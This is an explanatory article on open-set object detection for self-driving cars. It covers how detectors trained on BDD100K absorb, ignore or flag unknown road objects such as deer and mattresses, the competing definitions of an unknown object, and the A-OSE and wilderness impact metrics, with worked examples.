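# Open-set object detection of unknown road users and objects

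## What a driving detector does with an object it was never taught

Object detection is the branch of computer vision that locates objects in an image and names them. A detector takes an image and returns rectangular boxes, each with a class label such as "car" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems use detectors to find other road users in camera images. Developers fix a detector's list of classes before training, and the detector cannot output any other label. Roads contain many objects that are not on any such list, such as deer, mattresses and fallen ladders. Open-set object detection is the attempt to build detectors that find objects of the listed classes (the known classes) and also box objects of any other class (unknown objects) and label them "unknown". Papers often call unknown objects out-of-distribution (OOD).

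A typical class list comes from BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving videos from New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and other parts of the United States. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *BDD100K*, provide boxes for ten categories in the frame at the tenth second of each video. *SalienDet* (2023), a paper on detection for autonomous driving, lists the categories as traffic sign, traffic light, pedestrian, car, motor, bus, bike, truck, train and rider. The list includes no animals. Only 179 of the more than 1.84 million labelled objects are trains, so *SalienDet* leaves that class out.

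### From image to boxes

Much of the research on unknown objects builds on the two-stage detector described in *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015). The proposal stage picks out regions that may hold an object, and the classification stage assigns each region a class.

The proposal stage begins with a convolutional network that turns the image into a coarse grid of numerical features. The network places nine reference boxes, called anchors, at every grid position, in three sizes and three shapes. An image of 1000 by 600 pixels gets roughly 20,000 anchors. For each anchor, the network computes a correction to the box's position and size, and an objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to enclose an object. "Object" has a narrow meaning here because Ren and colleagues define objectness as membership in a set of object classes as opposed to background, and training supplies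 examples of only the labelled classes.

Many of these boxes land on the same thing. To thin them out, the detector keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the best box still left. This is non-maximum suppression. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

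$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}$$

Two boxes 100 pixels square, one shifted sideways by half its width, share 5,000 pixels and together cover 15,000, so their IoU is 1/3. With an IoU limit of 0.7, suppression leaves about 2,000 boxes, and at test time the detector can keep just the 300 with the highest objectness for the next stage.

The classification stage comes from an earlier detector, described in *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015). It resamples the features inside each proposal to a fixed size and computes K + 1 probabilities that add up to 1, one for each of the K known classes and one for a catch-all background class. With the BDD100K class list, that makes eleven probabilities. The stage also computes a refined box for each known class. The detector then removes duplicates again, separately for each class, so a single object can end up with two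 boxes that have different labels. Finally, the detector discards every box whose class probability falls below a confidence threshold.

*You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced YOLO, a detector without a proposal stage. YOLO divides the image into a grid and computes boxes, confidences and class probabilities for every cell in a single pass. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, which also drops duplicate removal because it outputs a fixed number of predictions and learns to match each labelled object with exactly one of them.

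### Precision, recall and average precision

Evaluators grade a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people drew. A box counts as correct if it has the right label and its IoU with a labelled object reaches a threshold, often 0.5. A second box on the same object counts as an error. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector found. If an image holds four labelled cars and the detector draws five "car" boxes, three of them correct, precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/4.

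Raising the confidence threshold usually increases precision but can only lower recall. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off across thresholds. Evaluators sweep the threshold from high to low, plot precision against recall and take the area under the curve, so AP does not depend on the threshold later used to run the detector. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes.

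None of these numbers separately measures how a detector handles an object it was never taught, such as a deer. If no annotator drew a box around the deer, a detector is not penalized for missing it. A detector that labels it "pedestrian" gets one false positive, the same as for a box on a patch of random texture. Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020) gave the first formal statement of open-set detection in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*. They argued that standard benchmarks therefore overestimate how well detectors perform in the real world.

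The confidence threshold comes from the same kind of test. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025), an audit of how researchers test detectors on unknown objects, reports that they usually choose the threshold with the highest mAP on test images of the known classes. Raising the threshold can only cut the precision-recall curve short, which never raises mAP, so some further rule must settle the value in practice. But as the paper describes it, the choice does not involve unknown objects.

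### One deer, three outcomes

A Faster R-CNN trained on the BDD100K classes has not been trained to detect deer. If a deer stands on the road in front of the car, the detector's anchors still cover it, as they cover every other part of the image.

Suppose the proposal stage gives a box around the deer a high objectness score. The classification stage then has to divide a total probability of 1 among ten road classes and background. It gives "pedestrian" 0.8, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the detector reports a pedestrian to the car's software. The deer has been *absorbed*, meaning that its box carries the label of a known class.

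The deer's boxes can also score too low in objectness to make the top 300, or one can make the top 300 and the classification stage then gives background a score of 0.9. In either case, no box survives the threshold and the deer is *ignored*, so the detector's output is the same as if that part of the road were empty.

An engineer would want the detector to draw a box around the deer and label it "unknown", which makes the deer *flagged*. An ordinary Faster R-CNN cannot do this unless someone adds the ability, because none of its eleven outputs stands for an object outside the list of classes it was taught.

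Several papers include pictures of absorption. *Unknown-Aware Object Detection* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows a detector labeling a deer "pedestrian" with high confidence. A companion paper, *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022), shows a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K making an overconfident prediction on a moose. *Uncertainty Aware Proposal Segmentation for Unknown Object Detection* (2021) uses Mask R-CNN, an extension of Faster R-CNN that also outlines objects, trained on Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes. In two test pictures, the detector labels animals "person" with scores above 95%. The researchers picked these images to illustrate the problem, so the images show that absorption happens at high confidence, but not how often.

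Montoya and colleagues measured how often a driving detector ignores unknown objects, though not on roads. They tested a BDD100K-trained Faster R-CNN on general photographs that researchers use as a source of unknown objects. It drew no box above the threshold in 59% of the photographs from OpenImages and 45% of those from COCO. A driving detector may well detect nothing in such photographs because they look nothing like a road, so these figures don't show how often it would ignore a deer in traffic.

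### Why unknown objects end up with known labels

The classification stage computes a raw score $z_k$ for each output and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Only the differences between raw scores matter here. In an invented example, a deer gets scores of −2 for pedestrian, −6 for background and −7 for each of the nine other classes. All of these are low, but "pedestrian" still gets a probability of 0.93. *VOS* demonstrates the effect on a toy problem, with a classifier trained to separate three clusters of points in a plane. The classifier is confident even in regions far from all three clusters, because training never penalized confidence there.

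The background class is meant to catch objects the detector was never taught, but Dhamija and colleagues give two reasons why it often fails. First, the network can learn to reject grass, trees and sky because they appear in training images, but no dataset can sample the infinite variety of possible objects. Second, detectors with a background class compare each object class's probability with a threshold without checking whether background scored higher, because background tends to outscore the correct class even on known objects. With a threshold of 0.3, a deer that scores 0.6 for background and 0.35 for pedestrian is therefore detected as a pedestrian.

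RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, doesn't use softmax. It computes a separate yes-or-no probability for each class, so in principle all of them could be low for a deer. But Dhamija and colleagues write that classifiers of this kind also label unknown objects as known ones, often confidently.

The label depends largely on which known class the object resembles. In the general photographs in *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024), Faster R-CNN labels a goat "cow", and the older detectors in the comparison label a giraffe "cow", "sheep", "dog" or "horse". BDD100K has no animal classes. Its only classes for living things are pedestrian and rider, which may be why a deer is labelled "pedestrian", though single pictures are not enough to confirm this. Montoya and colleagues found, also on general photographs, that unknown objects similar to a known class are easier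 to localise than dissimilar ones and more often mistaken for a known class.

### Why training hides objects

Annotators label only the classes on their list. In BDD100K frames, they leave billboards, traffic cones and street lights unlabeled, as *Unknown-Aware Object Detection* points out. According to *Towards Open World Object Detection* (Joseph, Khan and colleagues, 2021), detection differs fundamentally from image classification because a detector's training images already contain many unknown objects, which the detector learns to treat as background. *Exploring Transformers for Open-world Instance Segmentation* (2023) gives the same reason why ordinary models cannot pick out new objects at test time.

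Faster R-CNN learns to treat unlabelled objects as background because of how it labels anchors for training. An anchor is positive if its IoU with a labelled box exceeds 0.7 or is the highest for that box, and negative if its IoU is below 0.3 with every labelled box. If an unlabelled traffic cone stands away from any labelled object, even an anchor that fits it perfectly is negative. Each training step samples 256 of the roughly 6,000 usable anchors in an image, and usually at least half of the sample is negative. Whenever the sample includes an anchor on the cone, training lowers that anchor's objectness score.

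In the classification stage of Girshick's recipe, background examples are proposals whose IoU with a labelled object is between 0.1 and 0.5. Proposals on an unlabelled cone standing by itself overlap no labelled object, so this stage never samples them, and only the proposal stage trains the detector to treat the cone as background. If an implementation drops the lower limit, both stages train it to do so.

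Training pushes the confidence of YOLO's cells towards zero wherever they hold no labelled object. There are so many such cells that Redmon and colleagues halved the weight of boxes without an object to keep training stable. DETR similarly trains every prediction without a matching labelled object towards a "no object" class, which Carion and colleagues compare to background and give a tenth of the usual weight.

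Whether this affects deer depends on the training images. If deer stand unlabelled in some of them, training suppresses deer directly. If there are none, the network has to extrapolate from cones and trees on one side and pedestrians on the other, and published findings differ on the result. *Tunable Hybrid Proposal Networks for the Open World* (2022) holds that most proposal networks overfit to the known classes, so many unknown objects go undetected. Joseph and colleagues rely on the opposite tendency. They treat the boxes with the highest objectness that overlap no labelled object as probable unknown objects, which can only work if objectness stays high for some unlabelled objects. Dhamija and colleagues do report that YOLO's objectness score is high for many unknown objects. Objectness probably carries over in part, more to some objects than to others, so a deer could be absorbed in one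 frame and ignored in the next.

### Three research tasks

Researchers work on the problem under three headings, which differ in what the detector has to deliver.

*Box-level rejection*, which papers call OOD object detection, starts after the detector has drawn its boxes. *VOS* treats it as a yes-or-no decision based on the probability that a predicted box holds an object of a known class. Boxes below a cut-off count as unknown, and researchers typically set the cut-off so that a high share of known objects, such as 95%, still passes. This can flag a deer that the detector absorbed into a known class. The proposal classifier in *Uncertainty Aware Proposal Segmentation for Unknown Object Detection* also calls the animals in its two pictures "person", but 12 of its 13 wrong detections have an uncertainty above 0.5, which a rejection rule could use. Rejection can't recover a deer that the detector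 ignored, because there is no box to judge.

*Open-set object detection* has had two meanings, as Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022) point out in *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection*. Early studies required only that unknown objects not interfere with the detection of known ones, so a detector that was never taught deer could ignore every deer and still pass. Later studies require the detector to draw a box around the deer and label it "unknown", which is harder but more useful on a road. This is now the usual meaning. It requires a definition of what counts as an object, such as whether a car's wheel is one, and Hosoya and colleagues consider the task ill-posed because it lacks that definition.

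*Open-world object detection* adds learning over time. In the definition by Joseph and colleagues, a detector starts with C known classes and labels everything else it finds as unknown. A person picks n classes of interest from those unknown objects and supplies labelled examples. The detector then learns the new classes without retraining from scratch on all the data and without forgetting the old ones. It now has C + n known classes, and the cycle repeats. A deer labelled unknown this year could be recognised as a deer next year. Tests on driving data often use ordinary traffic as the unknown objects. In its open-set test, *SalienDet* trains on the pedestrians and buses of nuScenes, another driving dataset, and then treats the trucks, bikes, cars and motorcycles of BDD100K as unknown. Such tests are convenient because the labels already exist, but cars are very different from unusual road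 objects such as mattresses.

Papers use these terms differently. Some also apply "open-set" to text-prompted detectors, which look for whatever classes a user types in. The survey *Open World Object Detection* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes text-prompted detection, which uses words describing the new classes, from open-world detection, which has no such information. Another survey, *Towards Open World Detection* (Bulzan and Cernăzanu-Glăvan, 2025), puts both under "open world detection". A reader comparing results therefore has to check whether the detector was given the names of the new classes, such as "deer", beforehand.

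## Deciding which objects count as unknown

Suppose a detector draws boxes labelled "unknown" on a roadside tree, the wheel of a parked car, a shadow and a plastic bag in the lane. Its precision depends on which of these count as unknown objects. If only the bag counts, precision is 1/4. If the tree and the wheel count too, it is 3/4. If the evaluator excludes the tree and the wheel, and also excludes the bag as too trivial, it is 0. Recall changes too, because the same decision determines how many unknown objects the scene contains. Labelling instructions settle such questions for known classes before anyone trains a detector, but someone has to settle them separately for unknown objects.

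The choice of which objects count as unknown can change a test set a great deal. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) re-examines COCO-Mixed, a set of general photographs with labels for both known and unknown objects. Some traffic cones in it have no label, so flagging one counts as a false positive. The paper's relabelled version has more than four times as many unknown objects. The researchers consider some images unsuitable for testing, such as a photograph of a soup in which they found it unclear whether the vegetables and meat are separate objects. Bulzan and Cernăzanu-Glăvan add that partly hidden objects make the decision even more subjective, and that researchers have no agreed way of labelling unknown objects.

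### Three versions of the task

Hosoya and colleagues call the earlier and later meanings of open-set object detection OSOD-I and OSOD-II, and add a third of their own.

- **OSOD-I:** the detector must find the known objects and must not give a known label to anything else.
- **OSOD-II:** the detector must also box every unknown object and label it "unknown".
- **OSOD-III:** the detector must box and flag unknown objects, but only those that belong to the same broader family, or super-class, as the known classes.

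OSOD-I needs no definition of an unknown object, because a "pedestrian" box on anything other than a pedestrian is wrong, whether it covers a deer or a tree.

Hosoya and colleagues argue that OSOD-II is ill-posed because a detector, unlike an image classifier, must first decide which parts of a picture to box. A classifier only has to name what the picture shows, so "none of the known classes" is always a possible answer. A detector learns from labels what to box for the known classes, but it has no guidance on whether to box a wheel, or a nut on the wheel. Evaluators have no rule for this either, so they cannot tell which "unknown" boxes are false positives, and they need that count to calculate precision and average precision. According to Hosoya and colleagues, researchers therefore fell back on measures built for OSOD-I, which record how often a detector gives unknown objects a known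 label.

Most researchers get round the problem by taking a dataset with many labelled classes, withholding some of the labels during training, and treating the withheld classes as the unknown objects. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *NEST*, still test this way, with the 80 classes of COCO. Having a fixed list of unknown classes makes recall computable, but it doesn't help with precision, because a box on something outside the list may be a mistake or a correct detection. A detector can also raise its recall by drawing more boxes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of their detector's gain came from using more of its 100 boxes per image on unknown objects, although with equal numbers of such boxes it still found 1.2 to 1.6 times as many unknown objects as its rivals. The charge of ill-posedness therefore holds for precision, while recall on a fixed list remains a usable but partial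 measure.

### Unlisted members of listed families

OSOD-III removes the ambiguity by limiting unknown objects to the same family as the known classes. If the known classes are cars, buses and trucks, the family is vehicles, and an unknown object is any other kind of vehicle. Evaluators can then decide in advance which objects should have a bounding box, so average precision works for unknown objects as it does for known ones. Members of a family also tend to look alike, which helps the detector find the unknown ones.

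One practical case is a car that moves to a region with unfamiliar traffic signs. Hosoya and colleagues imitated this by treating 230 kinds of sign in the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset as known and another 170 as unknown. The best of five methods reached an average precision of 51.8% on known signs and 9.9% on unknown ones. Across their tests, which also included general photographs of animals and vehicles, they attribute the poor results more to confusion between known and unknown classes than to badly placed boxes. A clear definition of "unknown" makes the score meaningful, but detecting an unlisted sign among hundreds of similar ones is still hard.

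Hosoya and colleagues used one family of classes per test, but road scenes contain several. In *Open-set object detection*, Ammar, Kiselov and colleagues (2024) extend the definition to a set of families and divide each into known and unknown classes. Any box on something outside these families counts as a false detection. This rule settles cases they found unclear in earlier work, such as trees, buildings and body parts. For OpenImagesRoad, their test set of road photographs, they also deleted classes for parts of objects, such as clothing. By the same reasoning, a wheel on a car would not count as an unknown object.

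An electric scooter fits this definition well. It is a vehicle, and BDD100K labels other vehicles, so a detector should flag it as unknown. Labelling it a motorcycle is an error, though perhaps a mild one. Ammar and colleagues consider a wrong label from the right family acceptable for some uses, such as "airplane" for a helicopter.

A mattress or a deer on a motorway belongs to none of BDD100K's families, so a detector that flags it gets a false positive and one that ignores it loses nothing, which is the opposite of what a driver would want. Adding a furniture family would not fix this for the mattress, because a detector needs known members of each family to generalise from and BDD100K has no labelled furniture. OpenImagesRoad also leaves out photographs that contain furniture or home appliances, so a road scene with a sofa in the lane could not enter the test. A family of "things lying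 on the road" would include mattresses, ladders and tyres, which don't look alike, and resemblance between members was much of the reason for using families.

Zhang and colleagues' detector sorts unknown objects into families such as "animal", because a zebra may move on its own and a fallen tree will not. It can use a family only if known classes appear in at least two of the family's branches. Zhang and colleagues measured how often unknown objects in general photographs have no usable family. They used two standard benchmarks that introduce COCO's classes in four stages, mostly a whole family at a time. In the first three stages, 90–97% of the unknown objects in one benchmark and all of those in the other had no usable family. When Zhang and colleagues spread the classes over the stages at random, the share was 54% in the first stage and 0% by the third. They label objects without a usable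 family "object" and do not score them as errors. That would be a reasonable way to treat the mattress too.

### Danger and novelty

The mattress matters because a car could hit it, and several road datasets base their definitions on this risk. *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a collection of unusual objects in real driving scenes, applies two criteria. Under the *risk* criterion, the object must block, or be about to block, a potential path of the car that carries the camera, which excludes trees and buildings beside the road. Under the *novelty* criterion, the object must either belong to none of the common classes of driving datasets or be an unusual example of one. The common classes are pedestrian, cyclist, car, truck, tram and tricycle.

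The mattress passes both criteria. An overturned truck can too, even though "truck" is a known class and a detector that detects it as a truck is correct. CODA therefore includes both unknown objects and hard examples of known ones, but more than 90% of its labelled objects belong to classes outside the common six. The criteria also need a lower limit on size. When searching laser scans for candidates, Li and colleagues removed everything at ground level, partly to exclude tin cans and small branches. This would probably also remove a plastic bag lying flat.

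A danger-based definition restricts what a test can measure. CODA's labels cover only the objects that meet its criteria, so a detector that correctly boxes a pram on the pavement would appear to be wrong. Li and colleagues therefore grade detectors by recall rather than average precision.

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) tests novelty and danger separately. Both tests use pixels rather than boxes, but their definitions also apply to boxes. An *anomaly* is an object that fits none of the 19 Cityscapes classes, wherever it appears in the image. An *obstacle* is any object on the road, known or unknown. The paper adds the obstacle test partly because class boundaries can be unclear. For example, a rickshaw is novel only if it doesn't count as a car, but hitting one is equally bad either way. Patches of drivable road that look different from the rest, such as shadows, are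 labelled "not obstacle". Street lights and distant mountains fit no Cityscapes class but are of no interest here, so the paper excludes their pixels from scoring.

AlShami, Kalita and colleagues (2024), in *COOOL*, use drivers' reactions as a guide to danger. They labelled hazards in 200 dashcam videos and recorded when the driver began to react. The hazards include plastic bags and smoke as well as kangaroos, wild boars and ordinary cars. A later description, *2COOOL* (AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2025), lists plastic bags blowing across the road among the rare obstacles. A bag does a car little harm, but a driver may still brake for it. The reaction alone doesn't identify its cause, however. When drivers reacted, the frame most often held three potential hazards and sometimes as many as 18, so a person still had to judge which one mattered.

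### The drivable area and ADOS

*Addressing Open-set Object Detection for Autonomous Driving perception* (Bunel, Guériau and colleagues, 2024) bases its definition of unknown objects on the information a car's control system needs. It defines an *object of interest* as anything that is an agent (its path follows from its own decisions), an obstacle in the drivable area, or a source of information about traffic rules. An unknown object is an object of interest outside the known classes, and anything that is not an object of interest is background. For example, a ball crossing the road is an unknown object, but a ball on a balcony is background.

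Their detector, ADOS, is a modified Faster R-CNN that estimates whether a box stands on drivable ground. It does so with the On Road Object (ORO) score, which depends on a strip of image around the foot of the box. To find the strip, take the lower third of the box B, enlarge it by 30% and cut away whatever lies inside B. With $B_{\text{under}}$ for the pixels that remain, the score is

$$\text{ORO}(B) = \frac{\text{number of drivable pixels in } B_{\text{under}}}{\text{number of pixels in } B_{\text{under}}}$$

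Roads, lane markings, pavements, bare ground and terrain all count as drivable. If the strip around a mattress has 1,000 pixels and 700 show road, the ORO score is 0.7. During training, pixel-by-pixel labels supply the true score, and ADOS learns to estimate it from the image. At test time, ADOS selects up to ten boxes per image from those that the classification stage would discard as background. It flags only boxes with an ORO score above 0.4 and an estimated overlap with some object above 0.5.

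Bunel and colleagues compared ADOS with the same open-set detector without the ORO score. On 400 images from the driving simulator CARLA, "unknown" boxes had a precision of 0.21 with the score and 0.16 without it, and recall was 0.10 with it and 0.11 without it. On real scenes from CODA, recall was 0.08 with the score and 0.10 without it. The score seems to remove some false alarms while slightly lowering recall, but both detectors missed about nine in ten unknown objects. Only ADOS had extra training on CARLA images, which may account for part of its higher precision there. Bunel and colleagues say that ADOS does not yet perform well enough for a safety-related system.

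Any definition based on location also depends on where the drivable area ends. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) takes the road and pavement pixels found by a separate network and adds any region they completely surround, because that network may leave an obstacle out of the road area. In LostAndFound, an older dataset of small obstacles, the labelled free space is a four-sided shape that does not follow the actual drivable area, as *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) points out. In ADOS, terrain counts as drivable, so a tree on a grass verge can get a high ORO score, although CODA's risk criterion excludes it. An unfamiliar sign on a gantry is an object of interest because it carries traffic rules, but it would score close to zero if there were only sky around its lower edge.

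### Unlabelled and unseen objects

Two tests can define unknown objects the same way but differ in whether those objects appeared in the training images. Ammar and colleagues distinguish *unlabelled* unknown objects, which appear in the training images without a label, from *unseen* ones, which do not appear there. The traffic cones in BDD100K are unlabelled. An electric scooter is unseen if the training images were taken in a city before electric scooters were used there.

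Unlabelled objects in the training images can lower a detector's test result, because ordinary training teaches the detector to ignore them, but they can also raise it. Some methods search the training images for unlabelled regions that look like objects and give them pseudo-labels, which are labels produced by an algorithm rather than a person. If the test contains the same kinds of object, the detector has in effect already been trained on them. Objects that never appear in the training images give no such advantage, and Ammar and colleagues consider them the more realistic test.

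They compared OW-DETR++, their own pseudo-label method, with OpenDet, which learns compact groups of known classes and treats the space between them as unknown. On general photographs with unlabelled unknown objects, OW-DETR++ flagged 36.0% of the unknown objects and OpenDet 14.5%. On OpenImagesRoad, where the unknown objects were unseen, OW-DETR++ flagged 74.5% and OpenDet 71.5%, but OpenDet had higher average precision on unknown objects, with 9.3% against 3.1%. This pattern is consistent with pseudo-labels helping most with unlabelled objects, but the two tests also differ in their images, classes and definition of an unknown object, so they don't isolate the effect.

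In real training data, an unlabelled region may hold an unknown object or a known one that an annotator missed, and *Towards Sparsely Annotated Open-World Object Detection* (2026) warns that a method cannot safely assume either. If it gives an overlooked car an "unknown" pseudo-label, it trains the detector to flag cars as unknown. An object described as unseen may also have appeared in training. Ammar and colleagues could remove training images that contained unknown objects only because OpenImages has extensive labels. In a dataset with ten labelled classes, someone would have to look through the images again. Most open-world detectors also start from a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of general photographs with many animals, so the network may already have been trained on deer even if the driving images contain none.

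### One scene under each definition

A detector trained on BDD100K might encounter an electric scooter and a mattress in the car's lane, a plastic bag blowing across it, and a deer standing still on the grass verge. Behind the deer is a tree whose shadow falls on the road, and one wheel of a parked car is visible. Under OSOD-I, the detector doesn't have to box any of these, and it errs only if it gives one of them a known label. For the other definitions, the table shows whether an "unknown" box would be correct.

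| Object | OSOD-II | Families of the BDD100K classes | CODA's risk and novelty | ADOS's object of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric scooter in the lane | Yes | Yes, a vehicle | Yes | Yes, an obstacle |
| Mattress in the lane | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, an obstacle |
| Plastic bag crossing the lane | Probably | No | Yes, if it blocks the path | Yes, an obstacle |
| Deer on the verge | Yes | No, no known animals | Only if about to enter the path | Yes, an agent |
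| Tree behind the verge | No rule | No | No | Unclear, if it stands on terrain |
| Wheel on the parked car | No rule | No, a part | No | No, part of a known object |
| Shadow on the road | No | No | No | No |

A detector that flags the scooter, the mattress, the bag and the deer has a precision of 1/4 under the family definition and 1 under Bunel and colleagues' definition. The box on the deer becomes correct under CODA's criteria once the deer starts moving towards the road.

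## Counting absorbed, ignored and flagged objects

Once a test set has labels for its unknown objects, an evaluator can count how many of them the detector flags, absorbs and ignores. For example, an invented test set of road scenes has 1,000 labelled known objects and 200 labelled unknown ones. At the chosen confidence threshold, the detector flags 30 of the unknown objects, absorbs 50 and ignores 120. It also draws 800 correct boxes on known objects and 200 false known-class boxes that cover none of the labelled unknown objects. It draws another 120 boxes labelled "unknown", 30 of them on the flagged objects and 90 on something else.

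Papers rarely give the three counts in this form. They use about ten metrics, and each leaves out part of the result.

### Absolute open-set error

Absolute open-set error (A-OSE) counts how often a detector gives an unknown object a known label. In the example, it is 50. Miller, Nicholson and colleagues (2017) introduced the metric in *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* while studying whether a detector's uncertainty could help it reject unknown objects.

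They fine-tuned SSD, a one-stage detector, on COCO and left dropout switched on at test time. Dropout randomly turns off some of a network's units, so repeated passes over one image give slightly different boxes and scores. Miller and colleagues ran up to 42 passes, grouped boxes whose IoU was at least 0.95, and averaged the class probabilities within each group. From the averages $q_i$ they computed the entropy:

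$$H(q) = -\sum_i q_i \log q_i$$

Entropy is low when one class has nearly all the probability and high when many classes share it. Groups with entropy above a cut-off were rejected as probable unknown objects.

The main test used 30,000 rendered images of indoor scenes containing 182 kinds of object, 100 of which are unknown to a detector trained on COCO. The table gives each detector's results at the cut-off with the highest F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall.

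| Detector | F1 | Precision | Recall | A-OSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SSD | 0.220 | 0.328 | 0.165 | 18,331 |
| SSD with an entropy cut-off | 0.227 | 0.392 | 0.160 | 12,638 |
| SSD with dropout, 10 passes | 0.270 | 0.364 | 0.214 | 20,991 |
| SSD with dropout, 42 passes | 0.309 | 0.347 | 0.278 | 32,034 |

Running SSD with 42 dropout passes raised its A-OSE by about 75%, but the detector also found many more known objects. When Miller and colleagues changed the cut-off so that the dropout version's F1 score matched plain SSD's 0.220, its A-OSE was 9,256, about half that of plain SSD. An A-OSE figure therefore means little without the precision and recall at the same setting.

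A-OSE also grows with the number of unknown objects in the test. Montoya and colleagues therefore introduced the normalised open-set error (nOSE), which divides it by the number of labelled unknown objects:

$$\text{nOSE} = \frac{\text{A-OSE}}{\text{labelled unknown objects}} = \frac{50}{200} = 25\%$$

This makes test sets of different sizes comparable. Neither metric includes the 120 ignored objects as errors.

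### Wilderness impact

Dhamija and colleagues measured how much unknown objects harm the detection of known ones. They compared Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and YOLOv2, all trained on PASCAL VOC, a set of general photographs with 20 labelled classes. *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (2022), which introduced OpenDet, reports that they added varying numbers of COCO photographs to the VOC ones for the open-set test. In one of their pictures of unknown objects, which include an elephant, Faster R-CNN labelled one box "cow" with a score of 0.96 and another "horse" with 0.93. According to Joseph and colleagues, Faster R-CNN still coped better with unknown objects than the other two detectors.

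Joseph and colleagues later ran a similar test that mixed VOC photographs with an equal number of COCO photographs of unknown objects. Faster R-CNN's mAP on the known classes fell from 81.9% to 77.1%, and that of a detector with Miller and colleagues' dropout method fell from 78.2% to 71.1%.

Dhamija and colleagues' metric, wilderness impact (WI), expresses such a loss in terms of precision. With $P_K$ for precision on the known classes before unknown objects enter the test, and $P_{K \cup U}$ for precision afterwards,

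$$\text{WI} = \frac{P_K}{P_{K \cup U}} - 1$$

In the example, $P_K$ is 800/1,000, or 0.80. The 50 absorbed objects add 50 false known-class boxes, so precision falls to 800/1,050, or 0.762, and WI is 0.05. The OpenDet paper shows that the correct boxes cancel out of the numerator:

$$\text{WI} = \frac{FP_U}{TP_K + FP_K} = \frac{50}{800 + 200} = 0.05$$

Here $FP_U$ is the number of known-class boxes on unknown objects. $TP_K$ and $FP_K$ are the numbers of correct and false known-class boxes in the test without unknown objects.

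The short form shows two weaknesses of WI. First, WI depends on the mixture of known and unknown objects, so it is comparable only between tests with the same mixture. If the evaluator doubles the number of unknown objects and the same detector handles the new ones as it did the old, WI doubles from 0.05 to 0.10. Second, false boxes in the known part of the test lower WI. With 400 of them instead of 200, precision there drops from 0.80 to 0.67, but WI improves from 0.05 to 0.042.

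### A perfect score for ignoring everything

Suppose a second detector performs exactly like the first on known objects but ignores all 200 unknown ones. Its A-OSE, nOSE and WI are all zero, the best possible value.

That result is acceptable under OSOD-I, the task A-OSE and WI were designed for, but not under OSOD-II. Hosoya and colleagues point out that neither metric counts the reverse error, in which a detector labels a known object "unknown".

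A third detector uses the "unknown" label more freely than the first, so it flags 40 of the 50 objects that the first one absorbed. But it also makes the reverse error, labeling 200 correctly detected cars and pedestrians "unknown".

| | First detector | Ignores all unknown objects | Overuses "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, absorbed, ignored | 30, 50, 120 | 0, 0, 200 | 70, 10, 120 |
| A-OSE | 50 | 0 | 10 |
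| nOSE | 25% | 0% | 5% |
| WI | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0125 |
| Unknown recall | 15% | 0% | 35% |
| Unknown precision | 25% | No "unknown" boxes | 19% |
| Recall on known classes | 80% | 80% | 60% |

The third detector beats the first on A-OSE, WI and unknown recall. Its weakness shows only in its recall on known classes and, less clearly, in its unknown precision. The OpenDet paper reports a similar result for ORE, Joseph and colleagues' detector, which was tested on general photographs without its usual training on a validation set with labelled unknown objects. ORE's A-OSE was 2,909, against 15,118 for an ordinary Faster R-CNN. But ORE labelled many known objects "unknown", and its mAP on known classes was 54.0%, against 58.5% for Faster R-CNN.

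Hosoya and colleagues also object that both metrics describe a detector at a single confidence threshold. Researchers conventionally measure WI at the threshold where recall on known classes is 0.8. A-OSE includes every box with a confidence of at least 0.05, a threshold they had to look up in Joseph and colleagues' public code. When Hosoya and colleagues plotted both metrics over all thresholds, the ranking of the detectors changed with the threshold.

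The same change can improve one metric and worsen the other. In the OpenDet paper's tests of Faster R-CNN with Miller and colleagues' dropout method, increasing the number of passes from 1 to 50 improved A-OSE from 18,227 to 12,757 but worsened WI from 15.3% to 17.0%.

Using a single operating point is a serious problem when ranking methods in general. It matters less to an engineer who has already chosen a car's threshold, because a count made at that threshold describes what the car's software will receive. If the car discards every box below 0.5, however, an A-OSE measured at 0.05 includes many boxes that never reach the rest of the system.

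### Counting boxes or counting objects

Researchers disagree on what A-OSE counts. Joseph and colleagues describe it as the number of unknown *objects* given a wrong label, while Hosoya and colleagues describe it as a number of predicted *boxes*. Miller and colleagues counted groups of boxes, and their strict grouping rule often left several groups on one object. For example, SSD detected a drinks shelf as a refrigerator four times in a photograph from a campus robot, and Miller and colleagues counted four errors.

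Joseph and colleagues' results show that their A-OSE counts some objects more than once. At the second stage of their benchmark, the test set has 10,865 labelled objects from classes that are still unknown, but Faster R-CNN's A-OSE is 12,291. At the third stage, there are 6,039 such objects and the A-OSE is 9,174. A threshold as low as 0.05 makes this repeated counting likely, because an elephant can then keep both a "cow" box and a "horse" box.

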